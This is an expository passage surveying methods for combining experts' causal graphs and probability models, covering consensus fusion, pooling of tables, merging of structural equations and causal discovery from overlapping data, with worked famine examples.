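Each new expert can only shorten the list of independencies that everyone accepts, so the consensus graph tends to become denser as the group grows. Even one dissenter can make it dense. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 99 input graphs are identical and sparse, and the hundredth has many spurious connections. Strict fusion, which keeps only unanimous independencies, essentially reproduces the hundredth graph.

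Calculating probabilities from a dense graph is slow because the time required grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth. To find the treewidth, one turns the graph into a Markov network and triangulates it so that the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another is as small as possible. The treewidth is one less than the size of that group. In another example from the same paper, three graphs with a treewidth of 2 combine into one with a treewidth of 5.

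The paper also tests fusion on seven standard networks with 20 to 56 variables. For each network, the researchers made sets of 10, 30 or 50 variants by adding and removing arrows at random, with about three changes for every four variables. They combined each set and tried to estimate the combined graph's probability tables from 5,000 simulated cases. With strict fusion, the estimation failed at least once in 280 of 551 test settings.

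When estimation succeeded for the strictly fused graph, it took about 85 times as long as for the variants it combined. The resulting probabilities were off by an average of 0.055, compared with 0.038 for the variants, probably because the fused graph had far more numbers to estimate from the same data.

### Accepting independencies by quota

In 1993, Matzkevich and Abramson considered a less strict standard, under which the group keeps any independence that at least k of its m experts accept, so a lone dissenter can't fill the graph with arrows. But they found that representing exactly those independencies could take a collection of graphs covering every ordering of the variables and every set of k experts, which is impractical for all but the smallest models.

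A quota also lets the group claim independencies that some experts deny, and the accepted claims can have consequences that most experts deny. An example that leaves out rainfall involves Experts 1 and 2 from the famine case and a sceptic who thinks that conflict affects neither crops nor famine.

| Claim | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and crop yield are independent | yes | no | yes |
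| Conflict and famine are independent given crop yield | no | yes | yes |
| Conflict and famine are independent | no | no | yes |

With a quota of two, the group accepts the first two claims, that conflict gives no information about the harvest and that it gives none about famine once the harvest is known. Together these imply the third claim, so the group's model would treat conflict as irrelevant to famine, although two of its three experts think that conflict causes famine.

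Recent methods remove arrows to get sparser graphs, but they don't count how many experts accept each independence. *Structural Fusion of Bayesian Networks with Limited Treewidth Using Genetic Algorithms* (Torrijos, Gámez and Puerta, 2024) starts with the strict fusion and removes arrows until the graph's treewidth falls below a chosen limit, while keeping the graph as close to the strict fusion as possible. However, when 99 experts submit identical graphs and one dissents, the pruned graph still gives the dissenter's opinions too much weight.

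The method in the 2025 paper on genetic algorithms therefore searches for the graph with the smallest average distance from the experts' graphs. It measures the distance between two graphs by turning both into Markov networks and counting the lines that appear in only one of them. In the example with one dissenter, the average distance is 5.94 for strict fusion, 3 for the 2024 method and 0.06 for the new one. In the tests on standard networks, the new method's estimates failed in at most seven of the 551 settings, and its average error was about 0.041.

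The min-cut method of Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues also starts with the strict fusion. For each arrow, it calculates how many links must be cut in each expert's graph to separate the two variables the arrow connects. If the average is low enough, it removes the arrow. In a four-variable example with three input graphs, strict fusion loses an independence that all three imply. Removing one arrow restores it, but the fused graph then also implies an independence that holds in only two of the three.

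Their experiments used networks of up to 724 variables and sets of 10 to 100 graphs, with mixed results:

- **Random variants of artificial networks:** the method recovered the original graph from its variants, except for small differences in networks of ten variables.
- **Random variants of standard networks:** the combined graph was further from the original than a graph with no arrows at all, for every network but one.
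- **Graphs that an algorithm learned from separate samples of data:** the combined graph was usually closer to the truth than the average input graph.

None of these tests involved human experts. Random changes rarely put the same mistake into most of the graphs, so removing unpopular arrows tends to remove errors. But experts who have read the same textbooks may share a mistake, and the method could then remove a dissenter's correct arrows.

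### Reversed arrows and interventions

Reversing an arrow needn't change any prediction, but it can give the wrong answer about an intervention. Hana thinks famine causes conflict. Suppose she puts the probability of famine at 20%, and the probability of conflict at 80% if there is a famine and 30% if there isn't. Her overall probability of conflict is then 40%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of famine is 40% if there is conflict and about 7% if there is peace.

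The group can therefore draw the arrow from conflict to famine without changing her joint distribution. Whichever way the arrow points, learning that the region is peaceful should lower the probability of famine from 20% to about 7%.

Now suppose peacekeepers stop the fighting. In Hana's own model, this cuts the arrow from famine to conflict and leaves the probability of famine at 20%. Someone who read the reversed arrow as causal would expect the probability of famine to fall to 7%. He would also expect food aid to have no effect on conflict, whereas Hana thinks preventing famine would lower the probability of conflict from 40% to 30%.

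Matzkevich and Abramson acknowledge that reversing arrows does not preserve every type of relationship, and they intend their method only for Bayesian networks. The arrows that a reversal adds can be as misleading as the reversed ones. For example, the consensus graph for Hana, Igor and Julia has an arrow from rainfall to conflict, which none of them drew. Of the graph's five arrows, only the one from rainfall to crop yield represents a causal link that all three accept.

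## How are probabilities filled in once a graph is agreed?

Once a group has a consensus graph, each expert gives a probability for every entry in its tables, and the group pools the answers one entry at a time. It then multiplies the pooled tables to get a joint distribution. Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which rainfall (R) affects crop yield (Y), yield affects conflict (C), and yield and conflict both affect famine (F). The group's joint distribution is then

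Pr(R) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(C | Y) × Pr(F | Y, C).

If each variable has two values, every expert gives one probability for rainfall, two for yield, two for conflict and four for famine. That makes nine probabilities, compared with fifteen for the full joint distribution.

### Why the graph's independencies survive

The independencies follow from the form of the product, whatever numbers the group puts in the tables. The table for conflict has entries for good and bad harvests but none for rainfall, so once the harvest is known, learning the rainfall can't change the probability of conflict. This holds whether the group pools each entry linearly or geometrically. Carla and Dev's coins also stay independent, because their disagreement about the bell now affects only the bell's table.

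Shared independencies that don't follow from the graph can still disappear. Suppose two experts think that good rains have no overall effect on famine, because they improve harvests but also wash out the roads that carry food. The first thinks good rains raise the chance of a good harvest by 20 percentage points, and that a good harvest cuts the risk of famine by 50 points. That gives a benefit of 10 points, which the damage to roads cancels. The second thinks the figures are 80 and 25 points, which gives a benefit of 20 points, but also thinks the damage to roads is bad enough to cancel it. Averaging their tables gives figures of 50 and 37.5 points, and so a benefit of 18.75 points, but the harm from damaged roads averages only 15. The combined model therefore implies that good rains reduce famine, although neither expert thinks they do.

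This loss matters little, because the experts' agreement was a numerical coincidence. If all the experts draw the same graph and their probabilities contain no such coincidences, the method keeps every independence they share.

### Different weights for different tables

The probabilities in one table don't constrain those in another, so the group can weight the experts differently for each table. It could even assign each table to a single expert, though Bradley and colleagues note that consulting several competent people can have advantages.

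Groups that pool unconditional probabilities don't have this freedom if the events are logically connected. An example adapted from Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, uses three claims:

- Atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a certain threshold.
- If it is above that threshold, Arctic summers are ice-free.
- Arctic summers are ice-free.

Suppose expert A is certain of all three claims, while expert B accepts only the first. If the group adopts A's view of the second claim and B's view of the third, it will be certain of the first two claims and certain that the third, which follows from them, is false. Dietrich and List prove that if a rule pools each of these claims separately and preserves any shared certainty that one claim implies another, it must be a linear pool with the same weights for all three. In a Bayesian network, the group would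 pool only the first two claims and derive the third from a table, so no contradiction could arise.

### Asking an expert who rejects the graph

Some experts will have to fill in tables for arrows they don't believe in. Sometimes this is easy. Expert 1 in the original famine case doesn't think conflict affects harvests and considers the two independent given rainfall, so he can give the same probability of a poor harvest in war and in peace.

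Hana has a harder task if the group draws an arrow from conflict to famine, because she thinks famine causes conflict. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three things that the group might mean by asking her how likely famine is given conflict:

- **Evidential:** how likely is famine if she learns that there is conflict?
- **Causal:** how likely would famine be after an intervention that started a conflict?
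- **Hypothetical:** how likely would famine be given conflict if the group's graph were correct?

With the earlier numbers, Hana's evidential answers are 40% for conflict and about 7% for peace, while her causal answers are both 20%. Suppose the group averages her answers with Omar's. He thinks conflict raises the probability of famine from 10% to 50%, and he and Hana both put the probability of conflict at 40%.

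| | Famine given conflict | Famine given peace |
|---|---|---|
| Hana, evidential | 40% | 7% |
| Hana, causal | 20% | 20% |
| Omar, evidential or causal | 50% | 10% |
| Average with Hana's evidential answers | 45% | 8% |
| Average with Hana's causal answers | 35% | 15% |

Both tables give the group an overall famine probability of 23%, but they suit different purposes. If peacekeepers stop the fighting, Hana expects a 20% chance of famine and Omar 10%, so a group that trusts them equally should expect 15%, as in the causal table. If the agency only hears that the region is peaceful, it should expect about 8%, as in the evidential table. No single table gives both answers, so the group has to decide whether it wants to predict or to intervene before it asks Hana for her probabilities.

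Asking the hypothetical question would give the group answers that fit its graph, but Hana's own model doesn't contain those answers, such as how strongly conflict would affect famine if it were a cause. Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear whether such answers can be derived from an expert's Bayesian network, and leave the problem to future research.

### The direction of the arrows

Pennock and Wellman call pooling within each table separately "family aggregation", and show that the result can depend on which way the arrows point. In their example, two experts, here called Priya and Tom, give these probabilities for events A and B:

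| | Priya | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B given A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B given not A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| A given B | 0.143 | 0.914 | 0.529 |

If the arrow runs from A to B, the group's probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it runs from B to A, the probability is 0.63 × 0.529, or about 0.333, even though Priya's and Tom's joint distributions are the same in both cases.

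Their Proposition 2 shows more generally that no pooling rule can satisfy family aggregation, unanimity and nondictatorship together. The proof assumes that the group's distribution depends only on the experts' joint distributions, so it must be the same for any ordering of the events. If A comes first, the group's probability of A depends only on the experts' probabilities of A. If A comes last, the group's probability of A given all the other events depends only on the experts' probabilities of A given those events. Dalkey had proved in 1975 that no rule satisfying unanimity and nondictatorship can meet both requirements.

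Someone who reads the arrows as causal can reject the assumption about ordering. If everyone agrees that A causes B, the group has no reason to fill in probability tables for the reverse arrow or to require that those tables give the same answer.

Causal knowledge also gives some support to 0.30 in particular. As with Ana and Ben, averaging the two tables separately means assuming that the expert who is right about A is no more likely than the other to be right about A's effect on B. This is reasonable if the tables describe separate processes, such as the weather and its effect on crops. It is much less reasonable for the reversed tables, because how common B is and how often A occurs with B both depend on how common A is.

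This defence fails for a graph whose arrows only record independencies, such as the consensus graph for Hana, Igor and Julia, where an arrow's direction may reflect an arbitrary ordering. It is also weak when the experts disagree about the direction, because a single vote could then move the group's probability from 0.30 to 0.333 even though no expert had changed a probability.

If the experts learned their probabilities from separate sets of cases, a better answer than either is to aim for the distribution the group would have learned from all the cases together, as Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013) argue in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*. For experts who simply report frequencies, that distribution is the linear pool, with each expert weighted by her share of the cases. Suppose Priya and Tom have each seen 100 cases. A happened in 20 of Priya's cases, and B also happened in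 8 of those. A happened in 80 of Tom's, and B also happened in 64 of those. Together they saw both A and B in 72 of 200 cases, or 36%.

The group can also get 0.36 from tables if it weights each entry by the number of relevant cases. Tom has seen A four times as often as Priya, so his opinion about B given A should count four times as much. The group's probability of B given A is then 0.72 instead of 0.6, and its probability of A and B together is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The reversed tables, weighted the same way, also give 0.36. Since the group still multiplies its tables along the graph, it keeps the graph's independencies. But this method no longer satisfies family aggregation, because the weights in B's table depend on what the experts think about A.

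### Experts who agree about the outcome but not the steps

Pooling table by table can change the probability the group wants to know, even when the experts already agree on it. Suppose two experts think famine is possible only if there is conflict. One gives conflict a probability of 0.9 and famine given conflict 0.1. The other gives conflict 0.1 and famine given conflict 0.9. Both therefore put the probability of famine at 0.09. Averaging within each table gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times as much. Geometric pooling within each table also gives 0.5 for each step, so the result is the same.

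Averaging the experts' probability tables can give the group a probability outside the range of the experts' own. Priya gives B a probability of 0.56 and Tom gives it 0.70, but if the arrow runs from A to B, averaging their tables gives 0.525.

Whether 0.25 is a mistake depends on where the experts got their numbers. If they worked out the risk of famine from their views about the steps, their agreement may be a coincidence. Dietrich and List would call such a consensus potentially "spurious", as Mongin did in the bridge case, and they recommend pooling the basic claims first. If the first expert is right about conflict and the second about its effects, the risk is 0.81, and if the reverse is true, it is 0.01. Averaging these two cases with the two in which one expert is right about everything gives 0.25.

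But the experts may know the frequency of famine better than they know its causes. Suppose each has studied 100 seasons and seen nine famines. The second expert's 0.9 comes from only ten seasons of conflict, whereas the first expert's 0.1 comes from ninety. Weighting each estimate by its number of conflict seasons gives 18 famines in 100 seasons of conflict, and an overall famine probability of 0.09. Averaging the experts' probabilities equally at each step would instead give 0.25, even though they saw only 18 famines in 200 seasons.

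The group can also run each expert's network separately and pool only the final answers. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) calls this posterior linear pooling, as opposed to prior linear pooling, which averages the table entries. The paper compares the two methods on a 49-variable network of how people find their way through airports, with probabilities from 99 survey respondents. Prior pooling produces one network that is quick to update and query, whereas posterior pooling requires 99 networks, all of which have to be updated whenever there is new evidence.

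Farr and colleagues list losing the conditional independence structure as a disadvantage of prior pooling and preserving it as an advantage of posterior pooling. This is true only of the separate networks. Multiplying pooled tables along an agreed graph always preserves the graph's independencies, while averaging the outputs of several networks can destroy them, as it did for Ana and Ben. Farr and colleagues avoid that problem by pooling one variable at a time, so they never calculate a pooled joint probability for two variables.

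### Arrows that the graph leaves out

No choice of weights can make up for an arrow missing from the agreed graph. Bradley and colleagues raise this concern about sparse graphs produced by a high voting threshold. In the original famine case, a unanimity rule left conflict unconnected to famine. Even if every expert thought famine was four times as likely in wartime, the group would have to give famine the same probability in war as in peace. Bradley and colleagues leave open how to find a voting rule that is neither too permissive nor too restrictive.

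A missing arrow can be wrong even when all the experts leave it out. In an example from Maynard-Reid and Chajewska, two people each observe six cases and find two traits exactly independent. The traits occur together in three of the twelve combined cases, a frequency of 0.25, whereas independence would require about 0.243. The gap is tiny, but it shows that experts with little data can agree on an independence that their combined evidence contradicts, and two-stage aggregation would preserve that independence.

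Missing arrows also matter when decisions must be fair. In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) imagine a department head who asks two professors, Alice and Bob, for causal models of PhD admissions. She wants scores that are counterfactually fair, meaning an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. A score is certain to be fair in this sense if it uses neither gender nor anything gender affects.

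Alice and Bob agree that gender affects job experience, but only Alice thinks it affects which department an applicant studied in and, through the department, their final mark. The head keeps only the arrows that both professors draw. If the head combines the graphs first and then removes gender and its effects, the score can use the applicant's department, mark and cover letter. If she removes them from each professor's graph before combining, the score can use only the cover letter.

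That paper changes only the first stage of the method. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, by the same researchers, adds a second stage, which uses the combined graph only to choose which facts about an applicant to consider. Each professor's model then produces a score from those facts, averaging over everything else, and the head pools the scores. The researchers don't pool the professors' numbers variable by variable because the models use equations instead of probability tables, and the equations for one variable may have different inputs in different models, including inputs that the fair graph has removed.

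In their example, two applicants differ only in gender. Alice's original model gives the woman 4.72 and the man 2.72, while Bob's gives them 3.34 and 2.84. With only department, mark and cover letter as inputs, Alice's model gives both applicants about 3.02 and Bob's gives both about 2.31.

However, this comparison holds the department fixed. According to Alice, a woman might have studied in a different department if she had been a man, and then received a different score. The pooled score is therefore fair according to the combined graph but not according to Alice's. Removing the effects of gender before combining the graphs avoids this problem, but it means judging applicants by their cover letters alone.

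## How can models built on different variables be joined?

Voting on arrows and pooling table by table both require the experts to use the same variables, but experts from different fields seldom do. One famine expert's model might include soil moisture and another's food prices. The agency could ask them to rebuild their models from an agreed list of variables, but it might lose some of what each expert knows. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, by Dalal Alrajeh, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, offers a test of whether two models are compatible as they stand, and a rule for merging them if they are.

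### Merging structural equations

The models in that paper use structural equations instead of probability tables. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of its parents. Exogenous variables have no equations because factors outside the model set their values. Given those values, the equations determine every other variable, so all the uncertainty is about the exogenous variables.

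Suppose Expert 1, who thinks conflict causes famine directly, adds soil moisture to his model. Expert 4 leaves out soil moisture but includes food prices, and thinks conflict causes famine only by raising them. Both treat rainfall and conflict as exogenous.

| Variable | Expert 1's equation | Expert 4's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | low exactly when there is a drought | not in her model |
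| Crop yield | poor exactly when soil moisture is low | poor exactly when there is a drought |
| Food prices | not in his model | high exactly when there is conflict |
| Famine | happens if yield is poor or there is conflict | happens if yield is poor or prices are high |

Two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model's account contains the other's. Alrajeh and colleagues then say that the fuller model dominates the other for that variable. Expert 4's model dominates Expert 1's for famine because it meets three conditions:

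1. Expert 1 gives famine two parents, yield and conflict. In Expert 4's graph, these are also the only two of his variables that lead to famine without passing through another of his variables. Yield does so directly, and conflict does so through food prices, which he leaves out.
2. In Expert 4's graph, no exogenous variable affects famine except through yield or conflict.
3. If someone sets rainfall, conflict and yield to the same values in both models, both give the same answer about famine.

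By the same test, Expert 1's model dominates Expert 4's for crop yield. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the dominating model, and every other variable's equation from the only model that has one. In the merged graph, rainfall affects soil moisture, soil moisture affects yield, conflict affects food prices, and yield and prices both affect famine.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that a merged model never contains a cycle, and that everything the experts could work out about their own variables still holds in it. It can also answer questions that neither expert could answer alone, such as how to prevent a famine when there is both a drought and a conflict. If the agency only irrigates the fields, high prices still cause a famine, and if it only caps prices, the poor harvest still causes one, so it has to do both. Neither expert could work this out alone because Expert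 1's model doesn't include prices and Expert 4's doesn't include soil.

The second condition is hard to meet. If speculation by traders can also raise food prices, Expert 4's model allows a famine in a year with a good harvest and no conflict, which Expert 1's equation rules out. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore propose a weaker test. The models need to agree only when the exogenous variables missing from one of them have some default value. If the default is no speculation, Expert 1's and Expert 4's models are still compatible, but the agency can rely on Expert 1's conclusions only in years without speculation.

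### Famine, domestic violence and prisons

The original models of Experts 1 and 2 fail both tests. In Expert 2's graph, conflict affects famine only through yield, which Expert 1 also includes, so Expert 2's model can't dominate for famine. Expert 1's model can't dominate either, because it has a separate arrow from conflict to famine, while Expert 2 gives famine only one parent. The two experts also disagree about yield, since only Expert 2 thinks conflict affects it.

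A second pair of models comes from work on domestic violence by Sampson, Winship and Knight. The first expert thinks arrest policy affects the amount of violence, violence affects whether victims call the police, and their calls affect arrests. The second thinks violence affects arrests directly, and arrests affect repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. The models share two variables, violence and arrests. For both variables, the first expert's graph adds detail to the second's without contradicting it, so it meets the first condition.

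The other conditions hold only under added assumptions. Sampson and colleagues gave no equations, only plus and minus signs on the arrows, and they gave no sign for the second expert's arrow from violence to arrests. The conditions also require that the second expert either accounted for whatever drives arrest policy or worked in a place where the policy never changed. Alrajeh and colleagues observe that Sampson and colleagues merged the two graphs anyway, just as the formal rule would. The merged graph links arrest policy to repeat violence, which neither expert's graph did, so any advice based on that link depends on those assumptions.

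Alrajeh and colleagues built a third pair of models from Useem and Clayton's study of radicalization in American prisons. In both models, radicalization depends on order in the prison, the boundary between prisoners and radical communities outside, and missionary leadership inside. The models differ on what affects order. At Camp Hill in Pennsylvania, order depended on corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. In Texas, it depended on a rapid rise in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to help keep order, and deprivation. Neither model dominates for order, because each includes causes that the other lacks.

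This may not be a real disagreement, since a fuller model might include all six causes. But the two models don't show how the six would combine, such as whether corruption does more harm in a crowded prison. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore define partial compatibility, which lets the merged model include all six causes but leaves the equation for order blank where causes from both lists depart from their default values.

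Another way to avoid the clash is to split each model into parts and merge the compatible ones. The parts about the boundary are compatible. If radicalization requires all three factors, the authorities could reduce it in both prisons by changing the rules on street clothing or religious services, without having to determine what causes disorder.

Splitting a model into parts also lets experts work separately. After the death of Peter Connelly, known as Baby P, from abuse in 2007, each expert in the inquiries covered one area, such as the police or social services. Alrajeh and colleagues find some of the same parts in a model of Victoria Climbié's earlier death. They suggest that policymakers should favour reforms to parts that recur across cases.

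### What the merging rule gives up

Alrajeh and colleagues say that their rule can be seen as meeting every condition of Bradley and colleagues' voting theorem except neutrality. They say that universal domain, which requires an answer for every combination of graphs, "clearly holds", but their rule gives no answer for incompatible models such as those of Experts 1 and 2.

This exception is large because when all the experts use the same variables, as the theorem assumes, no expert can add an intermediate step that another left out. One model then dominates another for a variable only if both give it the same parents and the same equation, so the rule can merge two models only if they are identical. The rule is even neutral in those cases, because if experts who agree on every arrow all changed their minds about one, the group's verdict on it would also reverse. The condition the rule really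 gives up is universal domain. The rule is useful for experts who describe different parts of a system, but it can't help a group whose members disagree about the same arrows.

### Weighting the possible mergers

When some models are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues spread probability over every merger that is possible. The agency first states its confidence pᵢ that each expert is right. For each group I of experts whose models can all be merged, it then calculates

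(product of pᵢ for experts in I) × (product of 1 − pⱼ for experts not in I),

and divides by the total for all such groups. This is meant to be the probability that exactly the experts in I are right.

Suppose the agency's confidence is 0.6 in Expert 1, 0.5 in Expert 4 and 0.3 in Expert 2, whose model is incompatible with the other two.

| Experts who are right | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
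| Only Expert 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Only Expert 4 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Only Expert 2 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Experts 1 and 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 0.62. The remaining 0.38 is the probability of the cases the agency has ruled out, where either no expert is right or two incompatible experts both are. To judge an intervention, the agency adds up the probabilities of the models in which the intervention works. A price cap would stop conflict from causing famine in Expert 4's model and in the merged one, so the agency should give the cap about a 56% chance of working.

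The formula treats the experts' chances of being right as independent, which is hard to defend for compatible models. Such models agree on everything they both cover, so a mistake about a shared variable is a mistake in both. In one of the paper's examples, one expert's model is the same as another's except that it adds government corruption as a cause of conflict. If the larger model is right, the smaller one must be right too, yet the formula gives a probability of 0.21 to only the larger model being right.

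The paper also contains an arithmetic error. It reports weights of 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41 for the first domestic-violence model, the second model and their merger, but the formula gives 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 for the stated confidences of 0.6 and 0.7.

### Causes an expert rejected and causes she never considered

An expert may leave out an arrow because she considered a cause and rejected it or because she never considered it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, ask each expert to list the possible causes she considered for each variable. One expert's model "can explain" another's for a variable under two conditions. The first expert must have considered every cause that the second did. And whatever values those causes take, some setting of the first model's exogenous variables must give the result that the second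 expert reported.

This can reconcile Experts 1 and 2. Suppose Expert 1 never asked whether conflict affects harvests, and thinks they fail only in a drought. Expert 2 thinks they fail in a drought or a conflict. The two agree about peaceful years, so Expert 2 can explain Expert 1's observations by supposing they came from such years. Similarly, if Expert 2 never asked whether conflict causes famine by a route other than the harvest, Expert 1 can explain Expert 2's observations of famine. The merged model takes its equation for yield from Expert 2 and its equation for famine from Expert 1, which gives Expert 3's graph. But if Experts 1 and 2 had each considered the other's arrow and rejected it, their models would be incompatible. The agency therefore needs to ask, for each missing arrow, whether the expert rejected it or never considered it.

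Unlike the earlier rule, this one can overturn an expert's predictions. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, one chemist studies a reaction between two substances, and another studies how one of the substances forms. The first finds that in freezing conditions the reaction needs nine units of the two substances combined. The second finds that freezing adds two units of one substance, but assumes that the reaction always needs five. With three units of raw material for each substance, the second chemist counts eight units in freezing conditions and predicts a reaction. In the merged model there are also eight units, but the threshold is the first chemist's nine, so no reaction occurs.

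The merged model can also contain a cycle. Suppose one expert has studied how crop failure leads to famine and how conflict leads to migration, while another has studied how famine leads to conflict and how migration leads to crop failure. Neither graph has a cycle, but joining them creates one. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest a quick check: lay one graph over the other. If the overlay has no cycle, the merged model has none.

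Some mergers explain the observations too conveniently, because they need a different setting of an exogenous variable for almost every one. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest giving such mergers less weight, for instance by dividing each merger's weight by the number of settings it needs. In one of their examples, this reduces a merger's probability from about 0.47 to 0.28.

### Variables that nobody considered together

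The merged model of Experts 1 and 4 has no arrow between soil moisture and food prices, but neither expert has said that the two variables are unrelated. Expert 1 did not consider prices, and Expert 4 did not consider soil. A fuel shortage could stop the irrigation pumps and also raise the cost of transporting food, which would make dry soil and high prices occur together.

Two models with no variables in common always pass the compatibility test, because there is nothing to check. Their merger is just the two graphs side by side. If the agency then treats the exogenous variables as independent, it adopts an independence judgment that no expert made.

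Statisticians call a version of this difficulty the marginal problem, which is to find a joint distribution that fits several distributions over overlapping sets of variables. Suppose harvests fail in half of all years. One study finds that food prices are high in 80% of the years with failed harvests and 20% of the others. A second study finds the same percentages for high migration. No one has recorded prices and migration together, and the agency wants to know how often both are high.

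When the harvest fails, prices and migration are each high 80% of the time, so both must be high at least 60% of the time and can't both be high more than 80% of the time. In other years, the figure is between 0% and 20%. Since each kind of year makes up half the total, the overall probability that both are high is between 0.30 and 0.50. If the two are independent given the harvest, it is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

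The agency should use 0.34 only if it has a causal reason, such as believing that harvests affect both prices and migration and that nothing else connects them. If conflict also raises both, the probability could be as high as 0.50. Without the harvest data, the agency would know only that prices and migration are each high in half of all years, and the probability that both are high could be anything from 0 to 0.50.

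The range can also rule out a causal model, even when no one has observed its variables together. Prices and migration can't be independent causes of failed harvests, because both would then be high in only 25% of years, which is below the lower limit. Dominik Janzing's *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) argues that causal models typically make especially strong predictions about variables that no one has observed together. A researcher could test the prediction of 0.34 by recording prices and migration in the same years.

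### Learning one graph from overlapping data

With enough data, an algorithm can sometimes work out how two variables are related even when no data set contains both. Suppose one survey records rainfall, crop yield and famine, while another records rainfall, food prices and famine. Rainfall and famine are correlated in both surveys, but they are independent given yield in the first and given prices in the second.

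It follows that yield and prices are correlated, provided no two effects cancel exactly. Every route that makes rainfall and famine correlated must pass through both yield and prices. If a route bypassed either one, rainfall and famine would still be correlated once that variable was known. The part of the route between yield and prices therefore makes those two correlated.

The surveys don't show whether yield or prices come first on the route. But if the agency also knows that rain comes before the harvest and the harvest before the prices, it can conclude that yield affects prices and prices affect famine. This holds even if rainfall and yield have a hidden common cause.

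In 2008, Tillman, Danks and Glymour developed an early algorithm for this kind of reasoning, called Integrating Overlapping Networks. In 2011, Tillman and Spirtes presented a method that merges overlapping data sets and returns a class of graphs that fit them. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos learn a model from each data set, then combine the models with a SAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy many logical constraints at once. Their 2015 work also covers data from experiments with different interventions.

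Some later methods return a single graph, but they need additional assumptions. According to *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025), by Bang and Didelez, one such method assumes that effects are linear and the variables are not normally distributed. Bang and Didelez instead build on the algorithm of Tillman and Spirtes and add knowledge about which variables come earlier, as in the harvest example. They prefer methods based on independence tests for studies that follow a group of people over time, because such data often have gaps, mix variable types, and include nonlinear effects.

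Learning a graph from each data set and overlaying the graphs is simpler, but hidden common causes make this unreliable. If one data set leaves out conflict, prices and migration may be correlated only because conflict raises both. An algorithm that ignores this possibility may draw an arrow between them that will stay in the overlay even if another data set includes conflict. Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026), in *I-CAM-UV*, add that an overlay reveals only some of the causal relationships, partly because some pairs of variables appear in no data set together. They start with a method whose graphs contain information about unobserved variables. They show that the true graph must be consistent with this information for every data set, and list all graphs that are. An agency that gets several graphs from this procedure can still rely on any arrow that appears in all of them.

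### How one study can correct another

Merging studies can also help answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient, Alice, who takes a treatment and wonders whether she would have recovered without it. She can't learn this from a trial of the treatment, because no one can both take it and not take it.

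To see how a second study might help, suppose that in a randomised trial half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The results are consistent with both possibilities and everything in between, so the probability that a treated patient who recovered did so because of the drug could be anything from 0 to 1.

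Now suppose a second study records a genetic trait that half of all patients have, but not who took the drug. Everyone without the trait recovers and no one with it does. Some patients in each group took the drug and some didn't. If nothing hidden influenced both who took it and who recovered, the drug can't have helped or harmed anyone, so a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway.

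Real studies seldom determine a single joint model. Gresele and colleagues analyse two yes-or-no causes of a yes-or-no outcome, for which there are 16 ways an individual might respond to the causes. Two separate studies give at most eight independent constraints on how common each response is, so they usually leave a range of joint models. Together, the studies still narrow the range of possible models for each study, and can rule out some that fitted that study perfectly. Gresele and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can refute causal models by adding variables as well as by adding data. Their main analysis assumes no hidden common causes, which also means that the two causes must be independent. Researchers could check that independence by recording both causes in the same people.

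A related problem is predicting the effect of intervening on two variables at once from studies that intervened on only one at a time. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) describes several ways to do this, which rely on assumptions such as linear effects or normally distributed noise. For example, an agency that plans to irrigate fields and cap prices together could not predict the result from separate trials of the two policies without some assumption about how their effects combine.

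### Shared names and different meanings

All these methods depend on identifying which variables the models share, and matching them by name is unreliable. Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same name mean the same thing, and say that their approach doesn't cover cases where experts mean different things. Suppose Expert 1 counts fighting as a conflict only if it closes the roads, while Expert 4 counts any armed clash. Their equations look the same as before, so the models pass the test. But if the agency enters a small clash that leaves the roads open into the merged model, it will predict high prices and famine, although Expert 1 would expect neither.

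Experts may also describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) imagine two models of a forest, one covering hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and the other covering wolves, eagles, squirrels, red deer and fallow deer. To join them, a modeller can map red deer and fallow deer to a single variable for deer. She should then check that she gets the same answer whether she intervenes in the detailed model and converts the result, or converts first and intervenes in the coarse model. Schooltink and Zennaro use the largest difference between the two answers as a measure of error. If wolves hunted only one of the deer species, for example, adding deer would affect the number of wolves differently depending on the species added, so no single variable for deer could always give the right answer.

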